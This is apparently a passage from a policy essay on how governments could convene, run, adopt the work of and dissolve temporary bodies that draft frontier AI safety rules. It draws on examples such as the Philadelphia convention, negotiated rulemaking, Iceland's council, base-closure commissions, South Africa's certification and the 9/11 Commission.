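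A government could also choose the experts by lot. California's Redistricting Commission draws some of its members at random from a screened pool, and the same method would stop an appointer from picking only AI experts it finds agreeable. The draw would need to be stratified by field because the pool is small. If 40 experts qualified and four of them knew about biological weapons, a simple draw of 12 would miss all four about 22% of the time.

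## Running the drafting: mandate, deadlines, evidence and votes

The legislature, agency or governor that convenes a drafting body usually decides what its members may write about, how long they have, how they get information and how many of them must agree. The convener should settle these terms before the members meet, because once members can see who is likely to win an argument, they will judge a voting rule or a deadline by whom it helps.

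### How narrow to make the mandate

A convener could ask for a protocol that tests whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, or ask how to make frontier AI safe. The narrower mandate is easier to staff, and anyone can tell when the drafters have finished. But it also settles many questions in advance. If the drafters concluded that the test would achieve little as long as each developer chose the score that counts as dangerous, the narrow mandate would leave them unable to change that.

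An agency that goes beyond its mandate may lose its rule in court, while advisers who do so cause little harm because legislators can ignore the extra recommendations. *Assessing Consensus* (Coglianese, 1997) describes how the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) added a 30% ethanol requirement to its rules on cleaner gasoline. The oil industry's trade association sued, and in 1995 a federal appeals court struck the requirement down because it violated the Clean Air Act. The court also awarded the association almost $238,000 in legal fees.

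The Philadelphia convention of 1787 is the best-known case of drafters exceeding their mandate. Congress had called it for the "sole and express purpose" of revising the Articles of Confederation, the agreement that then joined the thirteen American states. Within days the delegates set the Articles aside and began designing a new national government. Two of New York's three delegates left in July and later complained that the convention had no authority to replace the Articles.

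The delegates also changed the rule for adopting their text. Under the Articles, any change needed the approval of Congress and all thirteen state legislatures, and Rhode Island had used its veto in 1782 to block a tax on imports. Rhode Island sent nobody to Philadelphia and would almost certainly have blocked the Constitution too. So the delegates wrote that the Constitution would take effect once special conventions in nine states had ratified it, and only among the states that had done so. New Hampshire became the ninth in June 1788. North Carolina and Rhode Island joined after the new government had started work.

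James Madison defended the Constitutional Convention in *The Federalist* by arguing that its powers were "merely advisory and recommendatory", so its text had no force until the people approved it. This works well as a defence of the content, but less well as a defence of the ratification rule, because drafters who choose the threshold can pick one that their text will meet. The delegates could at least say that no state would be bound without its consent, but a federal AI rule would bind developers whether or not they agreed.

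A convener can deal with both problems fairly easily. It can let the drafters put anything outside their mandate in a separate document, so that legislators see the idea without having to accept it as part of the rule. It can also set the adoption rule by law before the drafters meet.

### What a short deadline gains and costs

A short deadline forces drafters to stop collecting opinions and make choices. It also helps with recruitment, because an engineer can take three months away from her job more easily than three years.

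Short deadlines cut into consultation first. The FRONTIER Act would give its Under Secretary 180 days to issue minimum requirements. Two 30-day comment rounds, each followed by 20 days for staff to read the comments, would leave 80 days for writing, testing and legal review. Agencies have dropped whole procedures for lack of time. Coglianese mentions food-labelling rules for which the agency decided that statutory deadlines left no time to negotiate with the affected parties. A 1993 White House review advised Congress to allow at least two years if it wanted agencies to negotiate.

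Drafters in a hurry also depend more on texts that others have already written. Virginia's delegates reached Philadelphia early, prepared a plan while they waited, and presented it in the first week of business. The convention then spent much of the summer amending it. A developer that has already drafted a bill, as Anthropic had in 2026, would have the same advantage over a body with eight weeks to write one. The convener could commission two or three competing drafts before the eight weeks begin, preferably from people who disagree with each other.

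The consequence of missing a deadline matters as much as how much time the drafters get. If a missed deadline means there is no rule, a member who opposes having one only has to keep asking for more evidence. The EU's AI Act avoided this by letting the European Commission write common rules itself if no adequate code was ready by August 2025. Developers who disliked the draft Code therefore couldn't assume that delay would leave them with no rules to follow. The Code's drafters missed their May deadline but finished before the Commission's power took effect.

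### A convention that lasts a month

The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed a much shorter deadline for a much larger subject. In a note for Forethought, a research organisation, he considers how governments should prepare for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up technological development so much that governments face a great many new problems within months or a few years. He calls the note work in progress and doesn't currently plan to develop it further.

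The United States would promise in advance to pause frontier AI development for one month once a certain threshold was crossed. A panel of leading experts would make the decision, guided by measures such as AI test scores, investment and economic growth. During the pause, the United States would host a convention to draft treaties on problems with few or no rules. Other countries could send delegates if they also paused verifiably and did nothing aggressive, such as stealing a model's weights. These delegates would have a say, but the United States would probably make the final decision.

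MacAskill argues that politicians find it easier to act on a sudden event than on a gradual change, and that the convention would give them such an event. It would also place the pause when extra time to think is most valuable. By then the danger should be clearer to everyone, and AI systems should be able to help with the deliberation. If a month was too short, the delegates could extend it.

MacAskill himself raises seven objections, several of which concern the American government's motives. One is that a country in the lead might prefer to race ahead and take all the power. He replies that a pause would make theft, interrupted supplies and pre-emptive attack less likely, and that leaders would have reason to fear an intelligence explosion that might remove them from office. Another is that even if the United States agreed to treaties, it might soon be strong enough to ignore them. He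 answers that it might keep its word anyway, or that the treaties could include guarantees, such as moving further AI development into an international project.

Other objections are about timing. If the explosion took only days or weeks, the delegates would arrive too late, and if it took many years, ordinary politics could handle it. MacAskill thinks it would most likely take several months to a few years. A pause would also hurt the leading country if it were only slightly ahead, and would give its rivals another month to steal its models. He expects a lead of more than a month and thinks rivals would gain more by joining the talks, but he admits the plan could fail for these reasons.

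Another possible objection is that the plan is useless because leaders who see the explosion coming will act without it, and the rest will refuse to pause. He replies that advocates can change how many leaders see it coming.

The last objection is that grand plans such as the League of Nations tend to fail once someone has to fill in the details, and MacAskill's reply to it is his least convincing. He points out that more specific treaties have done better, including the Chemical Weapons Convention and the agreement that created the World Trade Organization. But governments negotiated the first for more than ten years and the second for over seven. In its one month, his convention would have about three days for each of about ten subjects, including limits on AI development, new weapons, resources in space and the rights of digital minds.

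He suggests that most of the drafting would happen beforehand, as it often does with constitutions. This is realistic, but delegates would then spend the month mostly bargaining over prepared texts, and governments that had the resources to prepare good ones would have an advantage.

MacAskill considers immediate regulation the strongest alternative. A reader of the note adds that the explosion may never come, and that governments waiting for it could neglect dangers that build up gradually. The same risk affects any body that starts work only after a trigger. A convener could reduce it by setting a latest start date and starting earlier if the trigger occurs.

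### Getting developers' knowledge without giving them the pen

Developers know things that drafters need, such as how long a thorough test takes and which safeguards have failed. They can supply this information as witnesses without writing any of the text.

A good way to begin is to send every developer the same written questions. Drafters can then compare the answers, and a company that calls a precaution impossible will have to explain itself if a competitor already uses it. Meetings are useful for following up, but the drafters should log each one and publish who attended and what they asked for. The Federal Communications Commission already has a similar requirement. Anyone who lobbies its officials in person about a pending rule generally has to file a public summary within two business days.

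Neither method helps if a company leaves out bad news, so drafters also need the power to demand documents. The FTC used such a power in January 2024, when it ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about their investments and partnerships, without accusing them of breaking the law. A temporary drafting body has no such power unless a statute grants it, though Congress could instead require an agency to issue orders on the body's behalf. The body would also need secure storage and penalties for leaks, since the most useful documents might describe how to get past a model's safeguards.

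The drafting body also needs its own technical staff to interpret the documents it obtains. If it relies on a developer's engineers to explain the developer's test results, it gains very little from having them. Even three or four technical staff could rerun some of the tests and notice which ones the company didn't run.

### What comments do to a rule

In ordinary American rulemaking, companies give much of their evidence in written comments on an agency's proposal. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 federal rules for a 2006 paper. They found that agencies tended to change their final rules in the direction business commenters wanted, but not in the direction other groups wanted. This doesn't prove the changes were bad, because businesses may have found more real mistakes.

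*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reports that early studies found little sign that business had disproportionate influence, while later ones with more data found that well-resourced commenters did. It also cites a study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that agencies made no change to the binding text in about two-thirds of the places where they cited a comment. Agencies often mention comments to reject them, partly to build a record that will survive a lawsuit.

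Tran and colleagues collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, then used language models to extract the sources each comment cited. In comments of equal length, universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Businesses mostly cited websites, while universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. These results are closer to the opposite of earlier scholars' warning that well-resourced companies can gain an advantage by flooding officials with technical material.

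The study concludes that comments alone offer little support for the idea that industry captures regulators through superior information. This seems too generous to the companies, since the study counts citations, which don't measure how much a company knows. A developer's most valuable evidence is its own unpublished test results, which it can leave out of a comment. A short list of sources may mean that the company has little to say or that it is withholding a lot. The study also leaves out private meetings and can't show whether any comment changed a rule, because many of the proposals have not led to one.

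In the same study, 38 commenters, from universities and advocacy groups as well as companies and trade associations, made about 55% of all citations to a commenter's own work. Of the citations businesses made to their own research, 64% were to papers that had not yet been peer reviewed. Drafters could ask commenters to mark citations to their own work, so that ten references to one organisation don't look like ten independent findings.

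All these methods work better when the drafting body publishes its reasons. With each draft, it could release a table of the main proposals it received, who made them, whether it accepted them and why. The study of 854 rules suggests that an official reply can be mostly for show, so the table should also list the exact words that changed. Readers could then check whether only companies' proposals led to amendments.

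### Negotiating a rule with the companies it binds

American agencies have also tried letting the affected parties draft rules, through negotiated rulemaking. The Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking* (2006) describes how an agency sets up a committee of companies, campaigners, other affected groups and its own officials to agree on a proposed rule. The committee normally has at most 25 members, and a neutral facilitator can chair it. Agreement has to be unanimous unless the committee decides otherwise. The agency doesn't have to accept the result, and it still has to publish any proposal for comment. The committee ends no later than the day the final rule appears.

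Supporters of negotiated rulemaking promised faster rules and fewer lawsuits. A White House report from the 1990s claimed that 80% of the EPA's rules faced court challenges, but only 20% of its negotiated ones did. Coglianese checked both promises against the record. He found that by the end of 1996, federal agencies had announced 67 negotiated rulemakings and completed 35, which took 835 days on average. The quickest, on drawbridges over the Chicago River, took 179 days. One party walked out of the talks on standards to protect farm workers from pesticides, which took 2,528 days to complete.

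| EPA rules | Negotiated | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to complete | 1,013 days (12 rules) | 1,108 days (the more substantial rules begun in fiscal years 1987–1990) |
| Share challenged in court | 50% (6 of 12 rules) | 35% (significant rules under two major statutes, 1980–1991) |

The earlier claim of an eleven-month saving was based on four negotiated rules. Across all 12, the saving was about three months, and it disappeared when Coglianese added three unfinished negotiations. The 80% figure for lawsuits was not based on any analysis. The lawsuit rate across all EPA rules from 1987 to 1991 was 26%.

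Twelve rules are too few to show that negotiation causes lawsuits. If negotiated rules faced the same 35% risk of a lawsuit as other significant rules, six or more of the 12 would end up in court about 21% of the time. But the data also don't support the promise that negotiation prevents lawsuits, even though the law directs agencies to pick rules on which agreement is likely.

The EPA negotiated its rule on cleaner gasoline in a committee that included the car, oil and renewable fuel industries and environmental groups. Within ten days of publication, the oil industry's trade association sued over the release of companies' data, even though it had sat on the committee. Fuel transporters, who had no seat, sued because the rule made them liable for fuel that failed to meet the standards.

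Philip Harter, one of the main advocates of negotiated rulemaking, called Coglianese's findings meaningless. He objected to how Coglianese measured time and pointed out that new legislation had delayed one of the slower rules. Coglianese replied in *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking* (2001) that Harter had no support for his criticisms and that the procedure's promises remained unfulfilled.

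*Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit* (Freeman and Langbein, 2000) gives a better defence of negotiated rulemaking, arguing that time and lawsuits are the wrong things to measure. Its evidence comes from a study, co-written by Langbein, of participants in EPA rulemakings. Those who negotiated reported learning more, thought the rules were better and were more satisfied than those in ordinary rulemaking. This held for business, environmental groups and government. The agency seemed equally responsive to outside groups under both procedures, which counts against the view that negotiation hands control to industry. But smaller groups found it harder to spare the time.

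Participants' satisfaction matters because a company that understands a rule and helped to shape it may comply more willingly. However, the study didn't measure whether the rules were better. It also asked only participants, and the fuel transporters would presumably have answered differently.

The law also requires agencies to consider whether a rule will significantly affect only a limited number of identifiable interests. That is largely true of a form for reporting AI incidents, but not of a test for biological weapons, because everyone is at risk and no committee of 25 could represent them all. Negotiation with developers is therefore better suited to reporting formats and audit logistics than to deciding how much danger is acceptable.

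### Closed rooms and open ones

Negotiated rulemaking committees generally have to meet in public. The delegates who drafted the US Constitution in Philadelphia, by contrast, posted guards at the doors and agreed not to publish anything they said. Madison later claimed that they would never have agreed on a constitution in public, because secrecy let them change their minds without embarrassment.

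The political theorist Jon Elster compared the Philadelphia convention with the assembly that wrote France's first constitution from 1789 to 1791, which debated before noisy public galleries. In his view, an audience makes speakers appeal to the public interest, whether or not they mean it, because openly selfish demands look bad. But it also encourages them to perform for the galleries and makes it hard for them to back down. In closed sessions, speakers can concede a point more easily, but they can also trade favours and make threats.

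The Philadelphia convention provides evidence both for and against secret drafting. Secrecy probably helped the large and small states compromise on Congress. It also helped New England and the Deep South reach a bargain in August 1787 that kept Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808 and let it pass shipping laws by a simple majority. No one at the convention represented the people whose enslavement this bargain allowed.

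Drafters of an AI rule could make a milder trade of the same kind. A member close to the large developers might accept an exemption for open models if a member from an open-model project agreed to delay outside audits by three years. Both members would gain something, but the rule would protect the public less. In an open session, they would at least have to defend the exemption and the delay on their merits.

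The usual compromise is to meet in private and publish later. The Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee releases minutes after three weeks and full transcripts after about five years. A 2018 study by Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat found that when members learned in 1993 that transcripts would become public, the less experienced ones prepared more thoroughly but became less willing to challenge their colleagues. Hansen, McMahon and Prat judged the overall effect on the discussion to be positive.

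A five-year delay in releasing the drafting record is too long for AI rules, since legislators have to decide within months whether to adopt the text. It would be sensible for the drafters to publish every amendment, its author and the votes on it together with the finished draft, so that legislators can see who asked for what. The transcripts of the discussion could follow a year or two later. The drafters would have to keep a few things confidential for longer, such as the questions in a weapons test, because a developer that saw them could train a model to pass it.

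### How many members must agree

A body that needs consensus gives every member a veto. This protects minorities, but it also gives an advantage to whoever is most willing to leave without a deal, and the others may win that member's agreement with wording vague enough to mean anything. Majority rule is faster and allows for clearer text, but the losing side may then campaign against the result, especially if it lost every vote.

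A two-thirds rule lies in between, but under it the majority has to bargain only if the minority holds more than a third of the votes. In Chile's first convention, the right held less than a third. A convener should therefore choose the threshold and the membership together.

In a drafting body with 15 seats and a two-thirds rule, a clause needs 10 votes, and any six members can block it. If three members own shares in a developer and must recuse themselves from a clause, whether it passes may depend on how the rules word the two-thirds requirement, an easily overlooked detail. The table assumes that the other 12 members all attend and that an abstention counts as a vote against.

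| Rule | Votes needed with 15 voting | Members able to block | Votes needed with 3 recused | Members able to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of all seats | 10 | 6 | 10 | 3 |
| Two-thirds of members present and voting | 10 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Majority of all seats | 8 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Majority of members present and voting | 8 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Unanimity of members present and voting | 15 | 1 | 12 | 1 |

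If the threshold counts all seats, each recusal has the same effect as a vote against. Supporters of the clause still need 10 votes but have only 12 members to get them from, so three opponents can stop it. This helps a developer that prefers no rule, because its former employees can make a clause harder to pass by declaring a conflict of interest.

Recusal is closer to neutral if the threshold counts only members present and voting. If the full body would have split 10 to 5 in favour, and two supporters and one opponent are recused, the vote becomes 8 to 4. The clause passes if the threshold is based on members voting, so that eight votes are enough, but fails if it is based on the full body and requires 10. If all three recused members are supporters, the clause fails under both rules, 7 to 5, and if all three are opponents, it passes under both, 10 to 2. Recusal decisions can therefore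 determine the outcome, so an ethics official from outside the body should make them.

Counting only the members present can let a minority of the body adopt a clause. If the quorum is eight and only eight of the 15 members attend, six votes are enough. The Philadelphia delegates also made use of the word "present" when they recorded the "unanimous consent of the states present", although three of the delegates in the room refused to sign.

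A better rule would count all members entitled to vote on the clause, whether or not they attend. Recused members would drop out of the count, so a clause would need eight votes from the 12 who remain. Nobody could lower the threshold by choosing a day when opponents were away. The convener could also set a minimum of eight votes for every clause. Otherwise, with six members recused, the remaining nine could pass a clause with six votes.

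A convener that expects frequent recusals could appoint alternates with similar expertise and no such ties. They would attend the discussions and vote when a member can't. That would keep the number of votes at 15, so the drafters would not have to argue about what two-thirds means during a dispute.

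## Adopting the text and dissolving the body

When a drafting body votes for a text, the result is a proposal, and someone else usually decides whether it becomes law. The people who adopt a technical rule tend to understand it less well than the people who wrote it. But because the authority to bind anyone comes from the adopters, a government can choose drafters for their expertise. The adopters also haven't spent months bargaining over the text, so they are more likely to ask why a clause is there.

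The forms of adoption differ mainly in whether the adopters can change the text and in what happens if they do nothing.

| Who adopts | Example | Can they change the text? | If they do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A legislature free to amend | Iceland's parliament, 2011–2013 | Yes | The text has no effect |
| A legislature with one vote on the whole text | US base closures | No | The text takes effect |
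| A regulator | FERC, for American electricity standards | No, but it can send the text back | The text has no effect |
| A court that checks agreed principles | South Africa, 1996 | No, but it can refuse the text and explain why | The text has no effect |
| Voters | Chile, 2022 and 2023 | No | Doesn't arise once the vote has a date |

### Iceland's draft and the parliament that never voted

Legislators who can amend a text can correct the drafters' mistakes. They can also cut a clause that companies dislike, as California's legislators did with the audit requirement in SB 53, or never vote on the text.

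After Iceland's banks collapsed in 2008, its parliament decided that citizens should draft a new constitution. In November 2010 voters elected 25 of 522 candidates. The Supreme Court annulled the election two months later because of faults in the voting booths and ballots, although nobody alleged fraud. Parliament then appointed the winners to a Constitutional Council. One declined, and the candidate who came 26th took the seat. The council worked from April to July 2011 and adopted its draft unanimously.

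*Constitutional Reform Revisited* (Ólafsson, 2025) reports that Iceland's parliament had no clear plan for the draft when it arrived. openDemocracy's *Democracy on Ice* describes how the council disbanded once it had delivered the draft. Parliament ignored suggestions to have the text translated for foreign experts, so a private society paid for the translation.

The legal scholar Björg Thorarensen notes that the draft went no further for more than a year. The delay mattered because two successive parliaments, with an election in between, had to approve any change to the constitution. In October 2012 about two-thirds of voters in an advisory referendum wanted the draft as the basis of a new constitution, though only about half the electorate took part. By March 2013, 32 of the 63 members of parliament, a bare majority, had declared their support, according to Verfassungsblog (2013). But party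 leaders postponed the matter, the government lost the spring election, and parliament never voted on the draft.

Thorvaldur Gylfason, who sat on the council, and others blame powerful business interests, especially the fishing industry. Ólafsson doubts this, because the debate never got far enough for anyone to clearly oppose particular clauses. But someone who can stop a popular text by avoiding a vote has no reason to attack its clauses in public, so the lack of clear opposition is weak evidence either way.

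Ólafsson blames both the council and parliament. Parliament gave the council a very loose mandate and didn't prepare for the result. The council avoided official contact with parliament while it worked and came to see itself as speaking directly for the nation, even though parliament had appointed it. His explanation and Gylfason's can both be true, since any interest group can easily stop a text that has no timetable or sponsor.

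The draft may also have needed repair. nordics.info's *Iceland's Constitutional Revision and the "New Constitution"* reports that academics worried about the draft's legal coherence because the council had borrowed from so many other constitutions. In an ordinary legislative process, the drafters would have answered such criticism or changed the text. But the council had disbanded, and parliament recalled it for only four days, in March 2012, to answer a committee's questions about the draft.

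### One vote on the whole list

American legislators could keep military bases open too easily. A 1977 law required the Defense Department to complete long assessments before it closed a large base, and opponents could challenge these in court, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Excess Military Infrastructure and the Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC) Process* (2025). Closures almost stopped. Even legislators who agreed that the military had too many bases could fight to keep those in their own district or state.

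Congress got round this in 1988 with an independent commission, and used the method again in 1991, 1993, 1995 and 2005. In the usual procedure, the Secretary of Defense proposed closures, and the commission reviewed them in open hearings and decided on a list. The president then accepted or rejected the list. If he accepted it, Congress had 45 days to reject it as a whole. If Congress did not reject it, the Defense Department had to start closing bases within two years.

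Both chambers had to pass a joint resolution to reject a list, and the president could veto it. He had already accepted the list, so its opponents probably needed two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto. If everyone voted, 146 representatives or 34 senators could save the list, whereas an ordinary bill needs a majority in both chambers. The last attempt was in 2005, when a committee of the U.S. House of Representatives (2005) reported on a resolution to stop that year's closures. The House defeated the resolution by 324 votes to 85.

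The single vote kept members of Congress from trading changes to the lists, but the cost estimates behind the lists were still inaccurate. By the 2020 fiscal year, the five rounds had cost $64.5 billion, about 50% more than the commissions first estimated. The last authority expired in 2006, and Congress turned down the Defense Department's requests for another round in six successive budgets.

An AI safety rule has some of the same politics. Compulsory audits impose an obvious cost on a few companies, while everyone else benefits only a little, so legislators are tempted to trade the audits away. If California's legislators had been limited to a yes-or-no vote on SB 53, they could have removed the audits only by rejecting the whole law. But unlike base closures, the clauses of a safety rule depend on each other. A mistake in the definition of a covered model could spoil the rest of the rule,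 and legislators who could only accept or reject the text couldn't fix it. They should be given a yes-or-no vote only on a text that outsiders have already seen and criticised.

Adoption by silence is also harder to defend when the text binds private companies instead of closing the government's own bases. Developers would probably sue, citing the limits American courts have set on delegation and appointments. Congress could reduce that risk by promising to hold a yes-or-no vote by a deadline, as it has done for trade agreements. Either chamber could still avoid the vote by changing its own rules, as the House did in 2008 when it suspended such a deadline to delay a trade agreement with Colombia.

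### Approval by a regulator

An agency with technical staff can check details that most legislators can't, such as whether a test is scored sensibly. FERC does this for electricity standards, and the European Commission and the member states' AI Board did it for the Code of Practice.

If the SEC misses its legal deadline for deciding on a FINRA rule, the rule counts as approved. FERC has no comparable deadline, so an electricity standard must wait until the commissioners act. For AI, an official who dislikes regulation could block a test protocol by ignoring it. Automatic approval would prevent this, but courts would be more likely to object to a private body's protocol if no official had approved it. It would be safer to give the agency a deadline and let companies or campaigners ask a court to enforce it.

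### South Africa's principles and the court that enforced them

South Africa's negotiators couldn't agree on who had the right to draft a constitution. The liberation movements held that only elected representatives did. The white minority government was prepared to give up power but feared what a majority would write. The Constitutional Court of South Africa's *Certification of the Constitution of the Republic of South Africa, 1996* (1996) describes the settlement they reached in 1993. They agreed on 34 principles that the constitution had to follow. An elected assembly would write the text within two years, and a new court would check that every provision complied with the principles before the text could take effect.

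On 8 May 1996 about 86% of the assembly's members voted for the text, far more than the two-thirds they needed. The court invited objections and received about 2,500 pages of submissions from five political parties and 84 other groups and individuals. On 6 September it refused to certify the text.

The Constitutional Court of South Africa's *Certification of the Amended Text of the Constitution* (1996) lists the faults in the first text. That text was too easy to amend, so it didn't properly entrench the bill of rights. It shielded an ordinary statute from constitutional review, did too little to protect the independence of watchdogs such as the Auditor-General, and didn't recognise individual employers' right to bargain collectively. It also gave the provinces substantially less power than they had under the interim constitution.

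The assembly had three months to respond. Using the judgment as a guide, it passed a corrected text on 11 October and got its certificate on 4 December. The second check took less than two months, compared with almost four for the first, partly because the judges had said exactly what was wrong. The largest opposition party in the assembly, which had objected the first time, didn't object again.

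This procedure has limits as a safeguard. The judges said they had "a judicial and not a political mandate" and that the wisdom of a provision was not for them to judge, so a foolish clause could pass if it complied with the principles. Some principles were also much harder to apply than others. To decide whether the provinces had "substantially" less power, the judges compared police, education, taxes and many other subjects one by one. They called this the hardest question in the case and admitted that the answer was partly subjective.

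Congress could adapt the method by writing a few principles before the drafters meet. A principle such as "no developer may choose both the test and the passing score" is easy to check, while "the rule must be proportionate" would only move the argument to the checkers. Federal courts couldn't check the draft against these principles, because they decide actual disputes and don't give advance opinions. A small panel of retired judges with technical advisers could, though its approval wouldn't prevent a later lawsuit.

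### Asking the voters

A referendum can give a text a strong claim to public consent, but voters can only accept or reject the text, and many may vote on their opinion of the government instead, as some researchers think Chileans did. The Philadelphia delegates sent their constitution to elected state conventions, whose members could debate it clause by clause.

A referendum is a poor way to adopt a testing rule. The United States has no national referendums, and few voters anywhere would read a test protocol. Californians can pass a state law directly, but the legislature then usually can't amend it without another popular vote, which would make frequent updates difficult. An advisory vote avoids that problem but may leave the decision unsettled. In Iceland, it let legislators consult the public without committing themselves to a decision.

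### When the body should end

A temporary drafting body can end on a fixed date, when it delivers its text, or when someone adopts or rejects the text.

A fixed end date is simple, but it works only if renewal is difficult. Under the U.S. Code, a federal advisory committee normally ends after two years unless the president or the official who created it renews it, or Congress has set a different term. In September 2025 the White House's *Continuance of Certain Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) extended a list of committees for another two years, including one on the preservation of the White House that dates from 1964.

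There are about 1,000 federal advisory committees, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Axes Expert Panels at Historic Clip Defying Agency Advice*. Since 1997, officials have closed an average of 39 a year and created 47. At that rate of closure, a typical committee would last roughly 25 years, despite the two-year limit.

An official who can renew a committee can also let it lapse before it finishes its work. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Axes Expert Panels at Historic Clip* (2025) reports that the Trump administration cut some 160 committees, almost a third of them against the advice of the agencies that oversaw them. Drafters who need the president's signature to finish their work may also be tempted to write rules he likes. Congress can avoid both problems by setting the committee's end date itself and allowing an extension only by statute.

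If the body dissolves when it delivers its text, the drafters can't linger, but nobody has the job of explaining the text to the people who must adopt it. If the body continues until adoption, its members have a reason to help, but they could stay for years if legislators never vote. It is probably best to dissolve the body soon after the text is adopted or rejected, with a fixed end date in case neither happens.

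### The 9/11 Commission's second life

Congress created the 9/11 Commission to investigate the attacks of 2001 and recommend ways to prevent more. Its mandate and funding expired 30 days after its final report, and it closed on 21 August 2004, according to a notice from the 9/11 Commission (2004). The members set up a private organisation, the 9/11 Public Discourse Project, to campaign for their recommendations because they didn't want them "filed on the shelf", as one member told the Associated Press (2004).

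All ten members of the 9/11 Commission joined the board of the 9/11 Public Discourse Project, according to Cruikshank and Hunt in *Lee H. Hamilton 9/11 Public Discourse Project Papers, 2003-2007*. A former senior member of the commission's staff ran the project, and charitable foundations funded it. The commissioners had planned to continue for one year, but the work was more complicated than they expected, and they raised money for a few more months. They testified to Congress, held public sessions and closed the project on 31 December 2005.

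In its last month, the 9/11 Public Discourse Project published a report card on the government's progress, *Final Report on 9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2005). The 41 grades were one A, 12 Bs, nine Cs, 12 Ds, five Fs and two incompletes. One D was for a board meant to protect civil liberties. The president had nominated its two leaders, but the Senate hadn't confirmed them, and the board had no staff, office or plan of work.

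Falkenrath (2005), in *9/11 Commission*, credits the original commission with the 2004 law that created a Director of National Intelligence but calls the report card its former members issued superficial. The commission could demand secret documents and sworn testimony, but its former members had no special access when they graded the FBI. He also asks whether they were measuring the government's progress or only its adherence to their recommendations. Falkenrath had worked on homeland security in the White House until 2004, so he was defending a record that was partly his own. His point about access is still a good one, and it would apply more strongly to former drafters of an AI rule who tried to judge developers' compliance from outside.

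It is hard to know how much the campaign achieved. Congress passed the intelligence law four months after the commission closed, while the former commissioners were lobbying for it, but the report had already put legislators under pressure in an election year. Legislators could at least keep asking the former commissioners what a recommendation meant, whereas Iceland's parliament had to reconvene its council to ask it questions.

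Private money would be a bigger problem for AI, because some likely donors own shares in developers. A government could avoid this by reserving part of the drafting body's budget to pay a few members to explain the text until the vote.

### Records, staff and the meaning of the text

When the 9/11 Commission closed, it transferred its records to the National Archives, whose *9/11 Commission Records* collection holds about 570 cubic feet of paper. The records of congressional investigations normally stay closed for at least 20 years, but the commission chose January 2009 as the opening date for its own. Archivists still had to declassify 420 cubic feet around then, according to the National Coalition for History.

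The commission belonged to the legislative branch, so the public can't use freedom-of-information law to get its records. If Congress sets up an AI drafting body in the same way, the statute should specify when its records become public. The drafters also need to keep sensitive material, such as the questions in a weapons test, separate from ordinary minutes as they work, so that a few dangerous pages don't delay the release of everything else.

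It helps if some of the staff move to the agency that will enforce the rule, because they can answer questions that the written records leave open. An engineer who knows why the protocol allows ten attempts per question rather than three could save her new colleagues months of work. Two or three people for a year would probably be enough. If the whole staff moved, the drafting body would in effect continue under another name.

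Authority to interpret the text should pass to the agency and the courts. James Madison, who helped draft the Constitution, told the House of Representatives in 1796 that anyone who wanted guidance beyond its words should look to the state conventions that ratified it, not to the convention that drafted it. A former drafter may remember what she meant by a clause, but the adopters voted for the text. If the drafters want their explanation to count, they can write it down and ask the adopters to approve it with the rule.

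### Barring drafters from the jobs they create

In May 1791 Maximilien Robespierre persuaded the assembly writing France's first constitution to bar its own members from the next legislature. Jon Elster has developed the argument for such rules. People who expect to hold an office are likely to give it too much power, and an assembly that will later serve as the legislature has a reason to weaken the other branches of government.

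South Africa's experience offers some support for this. Its constitutional assembly was also its national parliament, and the assembly's first text made the constitution too easy for parliament to amend and took power away from the provinces. Both faults favoured parliament, though the drafters may have had other reasons, such as wanting to overcome the divisions of apartheid.

Critics say the French rule wasted experience. None of the 745 members of the new legislature had sat in the old one, and they had to run a constitution they hadn't written. Within a year France was at war and the monarchy had fallen. However, the king had tried to flee France in June 1791, before the constitution took effect, so experienced legislators might have failed too. The rule also didn't remove the drafters from politics. Robespierre kept much of his influence through the Jacobin Club, a political society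 in Paris.

The US Constitution has a narrower rule, which bars members of Congress from taking a federal civil office created during the term for which they were elected until that term ends. It doesn't cover outside experts on a drafting body, so a statute would have to impose the same restriction on them.

For AI, the ban should include private jobs that the rule creates. Otherwise, a drafter who defines a "qualified evaluator" could leave to run an evaluation company that fits the definition. Cooling-off periods address a different risk, since the company might have no tie to a developer. Barring drafters from the first appointment to each public post, and from working for licensed evaluators for two or three years, would probably be enough. They could still advise the new agency's staff, so the public wouldn't lose everything they had learned.

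### A body that stays and a text nobody defends

France's next drafting body, the National Convention, had no such ban and prolonged its own power. Voters elected it in September 1792 to write a constitution for the republic. It finished one in 1793 and voters approved it, but the Convention suspended it until the end of the war and continued to govern. In 1795 it wrote another constitution and required that two-thirds of the new legislature come from its own members.

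A body drafting AI safety rules could quietly make itself permanent, though it is unlikely to seize power. Early signs include asking for more time without saying which clause is unfinished, working on subjects outside its mandate, signing staff contracts that run past the closing date, and naming itself in the draft as the interpreter of the rule or the keeper of a list. Each of these can have an innocent explanation. For example, someone has to keep a list of dangerous capabilities up to date, but the drafters shouldn't give themselves that job.

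There are also signs that a text has no defender before the drafters deliver it. No legislator has agreed to introduce it, or the receiving committee hasn't set a hearing date. The drafters rarely speak with the people who would adopt it. Legislators praise the project in general terms but never mention a specific clause, and nobody is funded to answer questions after the drafters leave.

Enthusiastic supporters don't always help a draft get adopted. Ólafsson says Icelandic activists stayed loyal to the exact wording of the constitutional council's draft for years and attacked other attempts at reform. The prime minister's more limited amendments also failed in 2021. He concludes that the activists were too weak to revive the draft but strong enough to block any other reform. A useful defender of a draft needs to be able to tell legislators which changes would do no harm.

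### From a finished draft to a binding test

Suppose Congress sets up a temporary body of 15 people to write a rule on testing frontier models for help with biological weapons. The body should write a short bill that sets out who must test, who chooses the evaluator and what happens after a failed test, and a longer protocol that contains the test itself. Congress would vote on the bill. Because the protocol will need corrections that shouldn't require an Act of Congress, an agency would adopt it.

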